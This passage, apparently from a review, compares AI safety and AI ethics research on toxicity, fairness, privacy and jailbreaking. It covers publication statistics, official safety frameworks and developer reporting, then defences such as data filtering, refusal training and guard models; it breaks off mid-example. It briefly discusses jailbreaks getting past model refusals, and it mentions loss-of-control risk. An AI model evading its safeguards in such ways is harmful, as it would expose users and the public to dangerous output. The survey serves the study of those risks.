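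Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the papers these conferences accepted, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics grew from 318 papers to 1,213, but the conferences almost tripled in size, so its share stayed between 5% and 7%. The number of safety papers grew fastest proportionally between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580, soon after the first wave of jailbreaking papers.

Some of this growth may come from researchers who stayed in the same field but began studying different models. Silva and Oduro counted attacks on image classifiers as reliability research and attacks on language models as safety research, so someone who did the first in 2020 and the second in 2025 would look like a newcomer to safety, even if their methods had hardly changed.

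Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, accounts for 34.9% of the safety papers, red-teaming for 19.3% and alignment training for 18.2%. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, deal with biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deceptive models or ways to control them, although such risks are prominent in public debate about AI safety. The count excludes preprints and company reports, where some of that research appears. Among the ethics papers, 42.1% are about fairness and 23.1% are about privacy and surveillance.

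The two sides mostly publish at the same conferences. The seven machine learning and language conferences published 97.1% of the safety papers (about 2,120) and 65.8% of the ethics papers (about 2,780), so over the whole period they published more ethics papers than safety papers. The separation is clearer at the three ethics conferences, which published only 63 safety papers in six years. A researcher can find all four areas at a large machine learning conference but will see little jailbreaking research by attending only FAccT.

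The content of the papers differs more than their venues do. In Silva and Oduro's count, 77.8% of ethics abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 11.3% of safety abstracts. General references to "harmful content" or catastrophic risk did not count. This rule almost guarantees a low figure for safety, because jailbreaking researchers usually describe harm as requests a model should refuse and rarely say who would suffer. Interpretability papers lower the figure further, since only 2% of their abstracts mentioned harm to people, compared with 22% of those on red-teaming. Without the interpretability papers, the safety figure would be about 16%, which is still far below the figure for ethics.

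The two sides also use different evidence. A paper could count under more than one heading:

| Method or evidence | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 68.5% | 93.8% |
| Human studies | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| Data from participants | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| Audits | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Deployed systems | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| Attacks | 3.5% | 21.4% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 2.2% | 37.6% |

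Ethics papers were about ten times as likely as safety papers to include a human study, but roughly nine in ten ethics papers still had none, and most relied on automated metrics. The sharpest contrast was in the study of model internals, which appeared in more than a third of safety papers and hardly any ethics papers. These figures come from titles and abstracts, so they miss any human study described only in the body of a paper.

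### How much comes from the definitions?

Silva and Oduro classified work on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper studied it mainly as a safety problem of the most capable models. This rule means that papers labelled as safety will rarely be about bias, whatever researchers think about the subject. Silva and Oduro acknowledged this and offered three checks on research about race, which they considered independent of the labels.

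They first counted the safety papers that mentioned race. Only 8 of the 2,182 did, and none named Black communities. This count depends partly on the labels, because the rules had already put most papers about racial bias in the other group. Still, the remaining safety papers seldom mention race, even in passing. Among 91 safety papers that evaluate harm and trustworthiness, a category whose definition includes biased output, none made race a substantial topic.

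The vocabulary check covered all 254 papers with a focus on race, whichever side they were on. The model labeled each abstract by whether it described the racial harm in the language of ethics, safety, both or neither. It labeled 245 papers as ethics and only 3 as safety or both. Some of the ethics papers were about safety measures, including studies which found that toxicity filters harm speakers of African American English. A second language model gave the same label in 96% of the cases it checked. But both models were given the same definitions of safety and ethics, so this agreement does not rule out that the definitions influenced the labels.

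The venue check is the most convincing, because where a paper appeared is a matter of record. The three ethics conferences published 55% of the race-focused papers but only 2.5% of all the papers in the collection. The four machine learning conferences published three-quarters of the collection but only 30 race-focused papers, compared with 85 at language conferences. Most race-focused papers therefore appeared outside the conferences that publish most safety research. Silva and Oduro attribute this to a narrow idea of whose harm counts as a catastrophe, but the figures would also fit a pattern of researchers sending papers to conferences whose reviewers know the subject.

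The two teams define "safety" differently. When Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers with those in the earlier network study, they classified 81.1% of its ethics papers as ethics but only 27.3% of its safety papers as safety. They put most of the other safety papers under reliability or general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller had included topics such as robustness and uncertainty in all kinds of models. Combining the two teams' figures, for instance by applying the 83.1% to the 2,182 safety papers, would therefore be a mistake.

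### Where the four areas fall

Both studies divide the research only into safety and ethics, so they cannot show how far apart each pair of the four areas is. The results are most informative about the distance between fairness and jailbreaking, because both studies place fairness under ethics and jailbreaking under safety, while privacy and toxicity are harder to classify.

Roytburg and Miller put privacy under ethics. Silva and Oduro put methods for protecting private data under ethics, but attacks that extract data from language models under safety. Under their rules, a researcher who extracts training data and a colleague who prevents extraction could belong to different communities, although they read the same papers.

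Privacy also makes "ethics" mean different things at different conferences. Silva and Oduro found that almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, concerned privacy. Ethics papers at FAccT and AIES more often dealt with governance, participation and accountability. A mathematician who works on differential privacy and a lawyer who studies hiring software thus count as members of the same community. This may be one reason ethics authors were so poorly connected to one another in the network study.

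Neither study includes the security conferences where privacy research on language models began. *Position* (2025), which argues that privacy involves more than memorisation, does include security conferences. It examines 1,322 AI privacy papers from 2016 to 2025, drawn from five machine learning and language conferences and three major security conferences, including USENIX Security. Silva and Oduro found 949 papers mainly about privacy in their ten venues. The two totals cover different years, so the difference between them doesn't show how many papers were missed. Still, estimates of how isolated privacy researchers are will be unreliable if they ignore some of the main places where those researchers publish.

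Toxicity research falls under both ethics and safety. Roytburg and Miller's keyword lists include "hate speech" and "online harassment" as ethics terms, but their instructions to the language model describe a safety paper with the example of a method for making language models produce less harmful content. A paper on reducing hate speech in a chatbot's output fits both descriptions. Silva and Oduro treated studies of bias in toxicity classifiers as ethics, and tests of whether models are harmless as safety. If toxicity researchers belong to both communities, forcing a choice between the two labels hides one of the main links between them.

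Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. One of the researchers read the title and abstract of every paper and assigned it up to three risks from a detailed list. Jailbreaking applied to 82 safety papers, while the closest ethics category, "jailbreaking and cyberattacks", applied to 7 ethics papers. Bias in automated decisions was by far the most common ethics risk, with 843 papers. Privacy appeared in both groups. Weak data protection rules came up in 107 ethics papers and mass data collection in 74, while 36 safety papers dealt with accidental violations of privacy or copyright.

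This count includes almost no toxicity research. The ethics list has a broad category called "discrimination, exclusion, toxicity", a name taken from DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy, which Kasirzadeh co-authored. But none of the specific risks in that category is toxic language, and only one paper falls under a separate heading for hate speech and harassment aided by language models. The ethics papers came only from FAccT and AIES, and toxicity researchers may have published elsewhere. In Silva and Oduro's data, about two-thirds of ethics papers appeared at machine learning and language conferences, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not search for ethics papers. They took their safety papers from an earlier review and from the publication lists of laboratories and individual researchers. These choices probably make the two sides look more different than they are.

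Only one of these studies gives jailbreaking and privacy their own labels. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) examined papers from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for language technology. They searched abstracts for "safe" or "safety" and read nearly 300 papers, of which 28% were irrelevant. They sorted the rest by hand into topics, including jailbreaking, privacy, and a joint category for toxicity and bias. Pairs of annotators agreed well on the topics, with an average score of 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

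| Area | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Yong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Both sides | Both sides | Ethics, but hardly any papers | Joint category with bias |
| Fairness | Ethics | Ethics, with rare exceptions | Ethics | Joint category with toxicity |
| Privacy | Ethics | Protection under ethics, extraction attacks under safety | Both sides | Own category |
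| Jailbreaking | Safety | Safety | Mostly safety | Own category |

The topics in Yong and colleagues' survey are closer to the four areas, but the survey was designed to find out which languages researchers study and did not measure collaboration between topics. Its search also favoured authors who think of their work as safety research, because it excluded fairness and privacy papers whose abstracts did not use the word "safe" or "safety". The survey grouped papers that covered several topics with papers on training methods in a general category called "LLM alignment", so it cannot show how often researchers combine areas.

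Research in all these areas focuses mostly on English. Yong and colleagues found that English-only papers outnumbered multilingual ones in every topic, and they found almost no multilingual work on privacy. About half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied. Closer collaboration among the areas would not necessarily correct this imbalance.

### Are the two sides moving closer?

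Silva and Oduro found that the share of ethics papers published at the three ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–2022 to 32% in 2023–2025, so a larger share of this research now appears where safety researchers also publish. But the share of safety abstracts that mention harm to people barely changed between those periods, going from 10.6% to 11.3%.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tested whether the wording of safety and ethics papers was converging by turning each title and abstract into a vector and comparing the two collections year by year. The collections grew more similar, mainly because safety papers became more like the average ethics paper. From 2024 onwards, ethics researchers also published more on malicious use, including jailbreaking.

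Similar wording is weak evidence of closer contact, though. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that researchers on both sides may be using the same AI tools to write, which would make their prose more alike. Both sides also now study the same chatbots, so a team testing for bias and a team testing for jailbreaks could describe the same model in nearly the same words without having read each other's work.

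## Which harms come first for each area, and which do official safety tests cover?

A team that tests a chatbot for bias and a team that tests it for jailbreaks usually have different ideas of the worst thing it could do. These priorities influence which tests researchers build and which ones companies and governments ask for. Official safety tests mostly focus on the same harms as jailbreaking research, and since 2025 several official documents have given less space to fairness and privacy.

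### What each area ranks first

Toxicity researchers put abuse first, a ranking that comes from comment moderation. They judge the text and seldom study its effects on readers.

Fairness researchers put discrimination first, especially in decisions about jobs, housing and criminal justice. They care about unequal power as well as unequal outcomes, because a company chooses the software and a rejected applicant can rarely inspect or challenge it. Silva and Oduro describe AI ethics as sociotechnical, meaning that harm comes from how people build and use a system as well as from the model. They also argue that racism against Black people is catastrophic, so a definition of catastrophe that excludes it reflects a decision about whose lives count.

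Privacy researchers start from people's rights over information about themselves. In the narrow view, the harm is a leak of a private record. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a broader view called contextual integrity, in which privacy means that information flows as the norms of its context allow. Judging a flow requires knowing whose information it is, what kind it is, who sends and receives it, and on what terms. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about their depression expects the doctor to inform a specialist but not an employer. An AI hiring assistant that finds the diagnosis in a file and mentions it to a recruiter violates those norms. An assistant can also do harm with public facts, for instance by compiling someone's address and daily routine for a stalker. A test for memorised training data would miss both failures.

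Jailbreaking researchers worry most about deliberate misuse, especially requests whose answers could do the most damage. Help with a biological weapon matters more to them than an offensive poem, even if the same attack can produce both. Very few users want help with such a weapon, but one who gets it might harm thousands of people.

Part of the disagreement is about how to weigh frequency against severity. If people use a system $n$ times, it fails with probability $p$ each time, and each failure does harm $h$, the expected harm is

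$$H = n\,p\,h$$

Fairness researchers can often estimate $n$ and $p$. With the gap of 2.12 percentage points that Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5-turbo, a million applicants with Black-sounding names would lose about 21,200 interviews. For a biological weapons attack, $h$ could be enormous, but there is little data on $p$. Two careful people can therefore disagree about $H$ by a factor of a thousand, and no bias or jailbreak test will resolve their disagreement.

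### Does attention to catastrophe crowd out present harms?

In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists and executives signed a statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Critics replied that such warnings distract from harm that AI already does. They included the editors of *Nature*, whose editorial *Big bang, low bar* quotes as dismissing "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected objections of this kind and turned them into an explicit argument:

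1. Discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

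The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Swoboda and colleagues find weaknesses in both. They found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the nearly eightfold growth in generative AI funding from 2022, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it attracted investors and made more people worry about where AI was heading. Academics, politicians and others with no company to protect signed the 2023 statement alongside executives. The second premise is also doubtful, because extra investment could pay for work on both present and future harms.

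A more practical version of the argument also assumes that attention and money for AI risk come from a fixed pool, so whatever goes to catastrophic risk is lost to fairness or privacy. Häggström (2026) argues in *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* that this supposed competition rests mostly on misunderstandings, and that the two fields would do better to join forces against people who want to accelerate AI development.

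Silva and Oduro's publication counts support part of this reply. The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled while safety research grew even faster, so the total amount of published research was not fixed. Some funders also gave more to critics of present-day AI. In 2021 the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $0.57 million over five years. In August 2023 it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years. Neither fact shows what fairness research would have received if fewer people had worried about extinction.

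Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk reduce public concern about present harms. In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five news headlines with short lead texts about existential risk. Others read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a uniform style so that only the topic would differ. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

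Headlines about existential risk made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In the first experiment, the headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The main evidence of lower concern came from the second experiment, where people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests ($p = 0.051$), and it did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 American participants.

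These experiments are good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make the public forget about bias. They are weaker evidence about how funders and testing institutes set budgets, because participants rated each risk separately and could rate them all highly, while funders and institutes have to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions right after people read the headlines, whereas the distraction argument is partly about what legislators and companies do over several years.

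The argument is most plausible inside an organisation that has a fixed staff and leaders who rank harms openly. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying in 2023 that digital intelligence overtaking humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. An institute that accepts this ranking has a reason to assign its next tester to the larger threat, even if total research on AI risk is growing.

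### Is fairness too vague to engineer?

Some developers give a different reason for doing little about fairness, which is that nobody can measure it properly. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit model developers. One said that bias was "very contextual" and that there were no evaluations for it. Another called most social impacts other than sensitive content "fairly nebulous and hard to measure". Their reasoning can be written as an argument:

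1. Engineers can work only towards a target that they can measure.
2. Fairness has no agreed measure, because what counts as fair depends on the context.
3. Therefore, engineers cannot build a general-purpose model to be fair.

Fairness research counts against the second premise, at least for particular uses. Silva and Oduro cite audits of face analysis and of a health algorithm, both of which produced precise numbers. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs that classify gender from photographs misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

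In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost and used that as a measure of need. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Without this disparity, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those the software selected automatically, instead of 17.7%. The researchers worked with the manufacturer to change what the software predicted, which reduced the bias by 84%.

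A defender of the argument could reply that fairness has too many measures, and that they conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from group A can do a job, and 40 of 100 from group B. An employer who invites exactly those people has an equal-opportunity gap of zero, because every qualified person gets an interview. The plain gap in invitation rates is $0.60 - 0.40 = 0.20$. To close that gap with the same number of interviews, the employer would have to invite 50 people from each group. That means rejecting ten qualified people from group A and inviting ten unqualified people from group B. The equal-opportunity gap would then be

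$$1 - \frac{50}{60} \approx 0.17$$

So the employer cannot satisfy both definitions, even though each is exact. Choosing between them is a moral and legal decision, which a law or company policy can settle for hiring. The developer of a general-purpose model has a harder problem because it does not know whether customers will use the model to screen applicants or write stories. That uncertainty is a good reason to test common uses separately rather than skip testing them.

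Developers also do not apply the same standard to attacks. Nguyen and colleagues found that judges of jailbreaks can disagree sharply. Companies have responded by trying to build better judges, and they test for jailbreaks in the meantime.

### What developers promise to test

Developers of the most capable models publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe the severe risks they test for and what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Most frameworks rely on if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will add stronger security and monitoring before releasing the model. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

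Their report also lists the risks that 12 companies' frameworks cover. A count from that list gives the following:

| Risk | Frameworks that cover it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical or similar weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks or malware | 11 |
| Loss of control, or AI that acts or does AI research autonomously | 9 |
| Manipulation | 3 |
| Discrimination | 2 |
| Loss of privacy | 0 |

None of the 12 frameworks lists toxic language or jailbreaking as a risk, but jailbreaking matters to almost all of them. A company that relies on refusals to keep weapons advice from users has to know whether an attacker can get past those refusals. The frameworks therefore commonly call for a further risk analysis, often based on red-teaming, once the safeguards are in place.

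The two frameworks that include discrimination come from NVIDIA and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and grades models on five levels of risk. At the highest level, an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, has to approve a detailed risk assessment. Cohere's looks at harm in ordinary use, including illegal discrimination, and grades it by likelihood and severity in the setting where a customer uses the model. Grading harm by setting suits fairness because the same model may discriminate in one job but not in another.

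Most other frameworks set thresholds for capability, which work poorly for discrimination. A model becomes more useful to a weapon maker as it learns more science, so it makes sense to test for the point at which the danger becomes serious. Discrimination has no such point, and in the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues, only the oldest model significantly favoured White-sounding names. A company that waits for a new level of capability before it checks for bias may already have discriminated for years. Silva and Oduro note that most frameworks have no trigger that would require a company to act if its model systematically disadvantaged Black users.

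Including a harm in a framework does not guarantee much protection, though. Bengio and colleagues point out that few outsiders have checked whether companies keep these commitments, and that the frameworks rarely set explicit numerical limits on risk.

### How official bodies narrowed their scope

The same focus on new capabilities now shapes several public documents. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park to give policymakers a shared summary of the science. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, had separate chapters on bias, privacy risks and technical methods for protecting privacy. The second edition, from February 2026, has none of these chapters. Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they list bias and privacy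 among the subjects they dropped.

The 2026 edition still covers jailbreaking in its review of safeguards against misuse. According to that review, attacks on these safeguards succeed less often than before but still fairly often. Neither edition has a chapter on toxic language.

Bengio and colleagues wanted their safety report to complement the work of others on broader concerns such as bias and privacy, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel. They did not claim that these concerns had become unimportant. The panel published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Still, a government official who reads only the safety report will now learn much more about loss of control than about discrimination.

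The European Union made a similar choice in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models and specifies four "systemic risks":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
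- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Companies also have to look for other systemic risks, and are supposed to draw on a longer list of examples that includes threats to privacy and non-discrimination and the spread of hateful content. Elsewhere, the code lists discriminatory bias and weak resistance to the removal of guardrails as possible sources of systemic risk. The code therefore mentions all four areas, but none of them is a risk that every company has to assess separately.

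The legal reason is again capability, because the code requires a systemic risk to be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since a small, old model can also discriminate or leak an address, a company can argue that neither harm qualifies. The independent experts who led the drafting had written the chapter for only 5 to 15 companies, and they asked the Commission to confirm this reading by stating clearly that the obligations concern risks specific to the most advanced models.

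The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected to this approach while the code was still a draft. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the AI Act itself lists harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risk, whereas the draft made them optional. The final wording is somewhat firmer because signatories agree to draw on the longer list, but it still leaves much to each company's judgment. Other European rules partly fill the gap. The AI Act has separate rules for hiring software, and data protection law covers personal information. These rules govern how systems are used and how data is handled, and they do not replace a bias test of each new model before release.

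When the British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme, according to The Independent. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

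People involved disagreed about how much had changed. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said publicly that it had focused on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description, unless bias was part of the official remit but only a small part of the actual work. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes a critic of the change, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how AI affects society.

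Kyle assigned work on bias to the rest of the department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways of dealing with the tension between safety and ethics: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. The British arrangement looks most like compartmentalised coexistence, which can work if each compartment has its own testers. But the programmes in Kyle's letter fund remedies and promote responsible adoption of AI, whereas the institute has a mandate to test models.

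The British case is also the best evidence for the distraction argument, since a public body with limited staff explicitly dropped one subject to concentrate on another. But it does not show that fear of extinction caused the change, because Kyle gave national security and public expectations as reasons, and most of the threats in the letter are crimes people already commit.

### What developers publish

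If public bodies leave bias and privacy to others, much depends on what developers test and publish themselves. In a 2026 study at the machine learning conference ICML, Reuel and colleagues examined the reports that developers released with 186 models, along with 248 sources published later. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 contained developers' results for both their own and other companies' models.

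The researchers scored each report on seven social impacts: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. For each impact, a report got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. The scores measure how much developers disclosed, so a model with a terrible result could score 3 if its developer explained the test well.

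Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. The gap is partly due to how Reuel and colleagues chose what to include. They found most outside studies by searching for each social impact by name, so these studies nearly always contained a relevant test, whereas they counted a developer's report even if it contained none. Outside studies still tend to be more detailed, so someone who wants to know how biased a model is will usually learn more from one than from the company that made the model.

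The quarterly scores that Reuel and colleagues published can be combined into yearly averages, weighted by the number of models:

| Year | Models | Bias and stereotypes | Sensitive content | Unequal performance | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.24 |

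Reporting on bias fell by more than a third between 2022 and 2024. Reuel and colleagues also found a decline when they compared successive models from the same developer, so the fall was not just the result of a changing mix of companies, such as more small developers with short reports. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, and only vaguely for its most recent one. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends.

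The decline was uneven. The average for bias rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, the highest since early 2023, and the average for privacy rose from zero to 0.64. The third quarter included only 11 models, so a few thorough reports could account for the rebound.

Privacy scores were low throughout but differed widely between companies. Google averaged 1.27 for privacy, OpenAI 0.47 and Anthropic 0.11. For bias, Google averaged 2.0, OpenAI 1.47 and Anthropic 1.22. Cohere scored 1.83 for bias, which fits the attention to discrimination in its safety framework, but only 0.17 for privacy.

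The interviews help explain these patterns. One person from a for-profit developer said that, in the current political climate, bias was "something we downplay", and that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Another interviewee said companies focus on toxicity because they fear for their reputation, a fear less closely tied to bias and unequal performance. Others mentioned a shortage of staff and of meaningful tests. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each reason is, and smaller organisations and companies outside Europe and North America were poorly represented.

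The average score for reporting on environmental impact fell from 1.71 in 2022 to 0.23 in 2025, although energy use did not become harder to measure. One interviewee said that companies had stopped reporting because they did not want to look bad. Reuel and colleagues conclude that some gaps in reporting on social impacts reflect real difficulty in measuring those impacts, while others reflect a choice about priorities.

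They consider privacy a difficult case because it lacks reliable methods. That is true of contextual integrity, where a tester has to know the norms of each situation. The reason is less convincing for memorisation, because developers have the training data that the standard test requires.

Reuel and colleagues did not score jailbreaking, and they excluded joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK institute because these covered subjects like biosecurity. Their figures therefore cannot show whether developers report more on jailbreaks than on bias. The figures also end in September 2025, before Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released their current models.

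System cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model, can cover all four areas and still be hard to compare. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 included tests of hateful content, stereotypes, requests for personal data and jailbreaks. The personal data test measured whether the model declined such requests, which depends on refusal training. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 measured how much training text the model reproduced. Both are privacy tests, but a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

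## Which techniques do the four areas share?

Toxicity and jailbreaking share the most defences because both concern what a model writes in answer to a single prompt. Few of those defences help with memorised data, and even fewer help with fairness gaps between groups. Developers can protect private data by teaching a model to decline a request for someone's address, or by trying to keep it from retaining the address. The privacy tests for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 measured different things because these approaches differ. Developers face similar choices with the other harms.

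### Filtering the training data

Developers can delete harmful text before a model learns from it. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter usually starts with a cheap test and applies a more careful one to whatever looks suspicious. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such a filter for biology that might help someone make a weapon:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The filter kept every training document that contained fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of them.
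2. A small classifier read the rest and estimated how likely each document was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filter deleted documents that scored above a threshold.

The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the language model. The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and deleted everything the word list flagged, which made up 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on one of two tests of the unwanted knowledge, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing biology, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred.

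Filtering training data helps against jailbreaks indirectly, because someone who gets past a model's refusals gains little if the model never learned the answer. But the filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so filtering offers little protection when a model can search the web.

Filtering seems to work less well against toxicity. Two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text before training and found that, after safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not a tendency such as rudeness, which requires no particular facts. This is still a hypothesis because it rests on comparing separate projects that used different models and data.

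Filtering training data helps protect privacy, but not completely. Google filtered the training data for its Gemma 2 models to remove both unsafe text and certain personal information. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models still memorised a detectable amount of their training text.

Group fairness is even harder to achieve by filtering, because a filter checks each document separately. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 biographies of surgeons in the training data are about men. Each biography may be accurate and polite, so none of them meets the filter's criteria for removal, and the model learns the imbalance.

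### Preference and refusal training

The best-known form of preference training uses a second model, the reward model, which learns to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. If $r(x, y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted chance that a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y^+) - r(x,\,y^-))}}$$

If a polite answer has a reward of 3 and an insulting one a reward of 1, the formula gives an 88% chance that the person prefers the polite one. Developers then adjust the chat model so that its answers get higher rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

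Refusal training can use direct examples instead of comparisons. As part of a method for making refusals more robust, Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, paired 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 4,700 harmless prompts with helpful answers. Of the harmless prompts, 200 merely looked harmful. In its basic form, this kind of training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log f(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;+\; \lambda\, L_{\text{harmless}}$$

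The first term is small when the model gives each token $y_t$ of the refusal a high probability. The second penalises changes in how the model answers harmless prompts, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

Both formulas suit toxicity and misuse, because a rater can see an insult or a dangerous instruction in the answer. They do not account for gaps between groups, which a rater cannot see in a single answer. To train against such gaps, developers would have to compare answers across prompts.

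In the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues, the newer models no longer significantly favoured White-sounding names, which looks like a counterexample. Preference training may have contributed to this, but the experiment did not isolate the cause, and some of these models had a gap in the other direction.

The effect on privacy is limited in a different way, because a model can learn to decline requests for a home address while its parameters still encode the address. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) classifies this as output suppression rather than removal. Suppression makes an output less likely but doesn't guarantee that the model could never produce it.

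### Guard models

A guard model works much like Perspective, the toxicity classifier, but usually has more categories and is often a language model itself. It gives each forbidden category $k$ a score $s_k$, and the system withholds the answer if any score reaches its threshold:

$$\text{block if } s_k(x, y) \ge \tau_k \text{ for any } k$$

Developers can add a category to a guard model or change its threshold without retraining the assistant. The guard can also catch a harmful answer after a jailbreak has stopped the assistant from refusing, so toxicity and jailbreaking research share this defence almost completely.

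A guard's thresholds are hard to set when harmful messages are rare. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A guard that catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others will block 950 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of the messages it blocks are mistakes. Guards can also make the same errors about dialects as toxicity classifiers.

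Some private data, such as a credit card number, has a recognisable form, so a guard can block it by pattern. A particular person's phone number is harder to block, because the guard must be given that number. Bogen and colleagues point out that an operator may therefore have to keep the information the person wanted suppressed.

Like a human rater, a guard sees one conversation at a time, so it cannot detect gaps between groups.

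### Removing a concept from a model's internal representation

Fairness researchers developed a more specific defence from word embeddings. Instead of judging the output, they try to delete information about a concept such as gender from the numbers that a model computes with. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this by projection. Let $g$ be a vector of length 1 that points in the gender direction, and let $v$ be the vector for a word. The product $v \cdot g$ measures how far the word leans along $g$, and projection subtracts exactly that part:

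$$v' = v - (v \cdot g)\,g$$

Here is an invented example in two dimensions, with $g = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and the word "nurse" at $v = (2,\ 1)$:

$$v \cdot g = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$$

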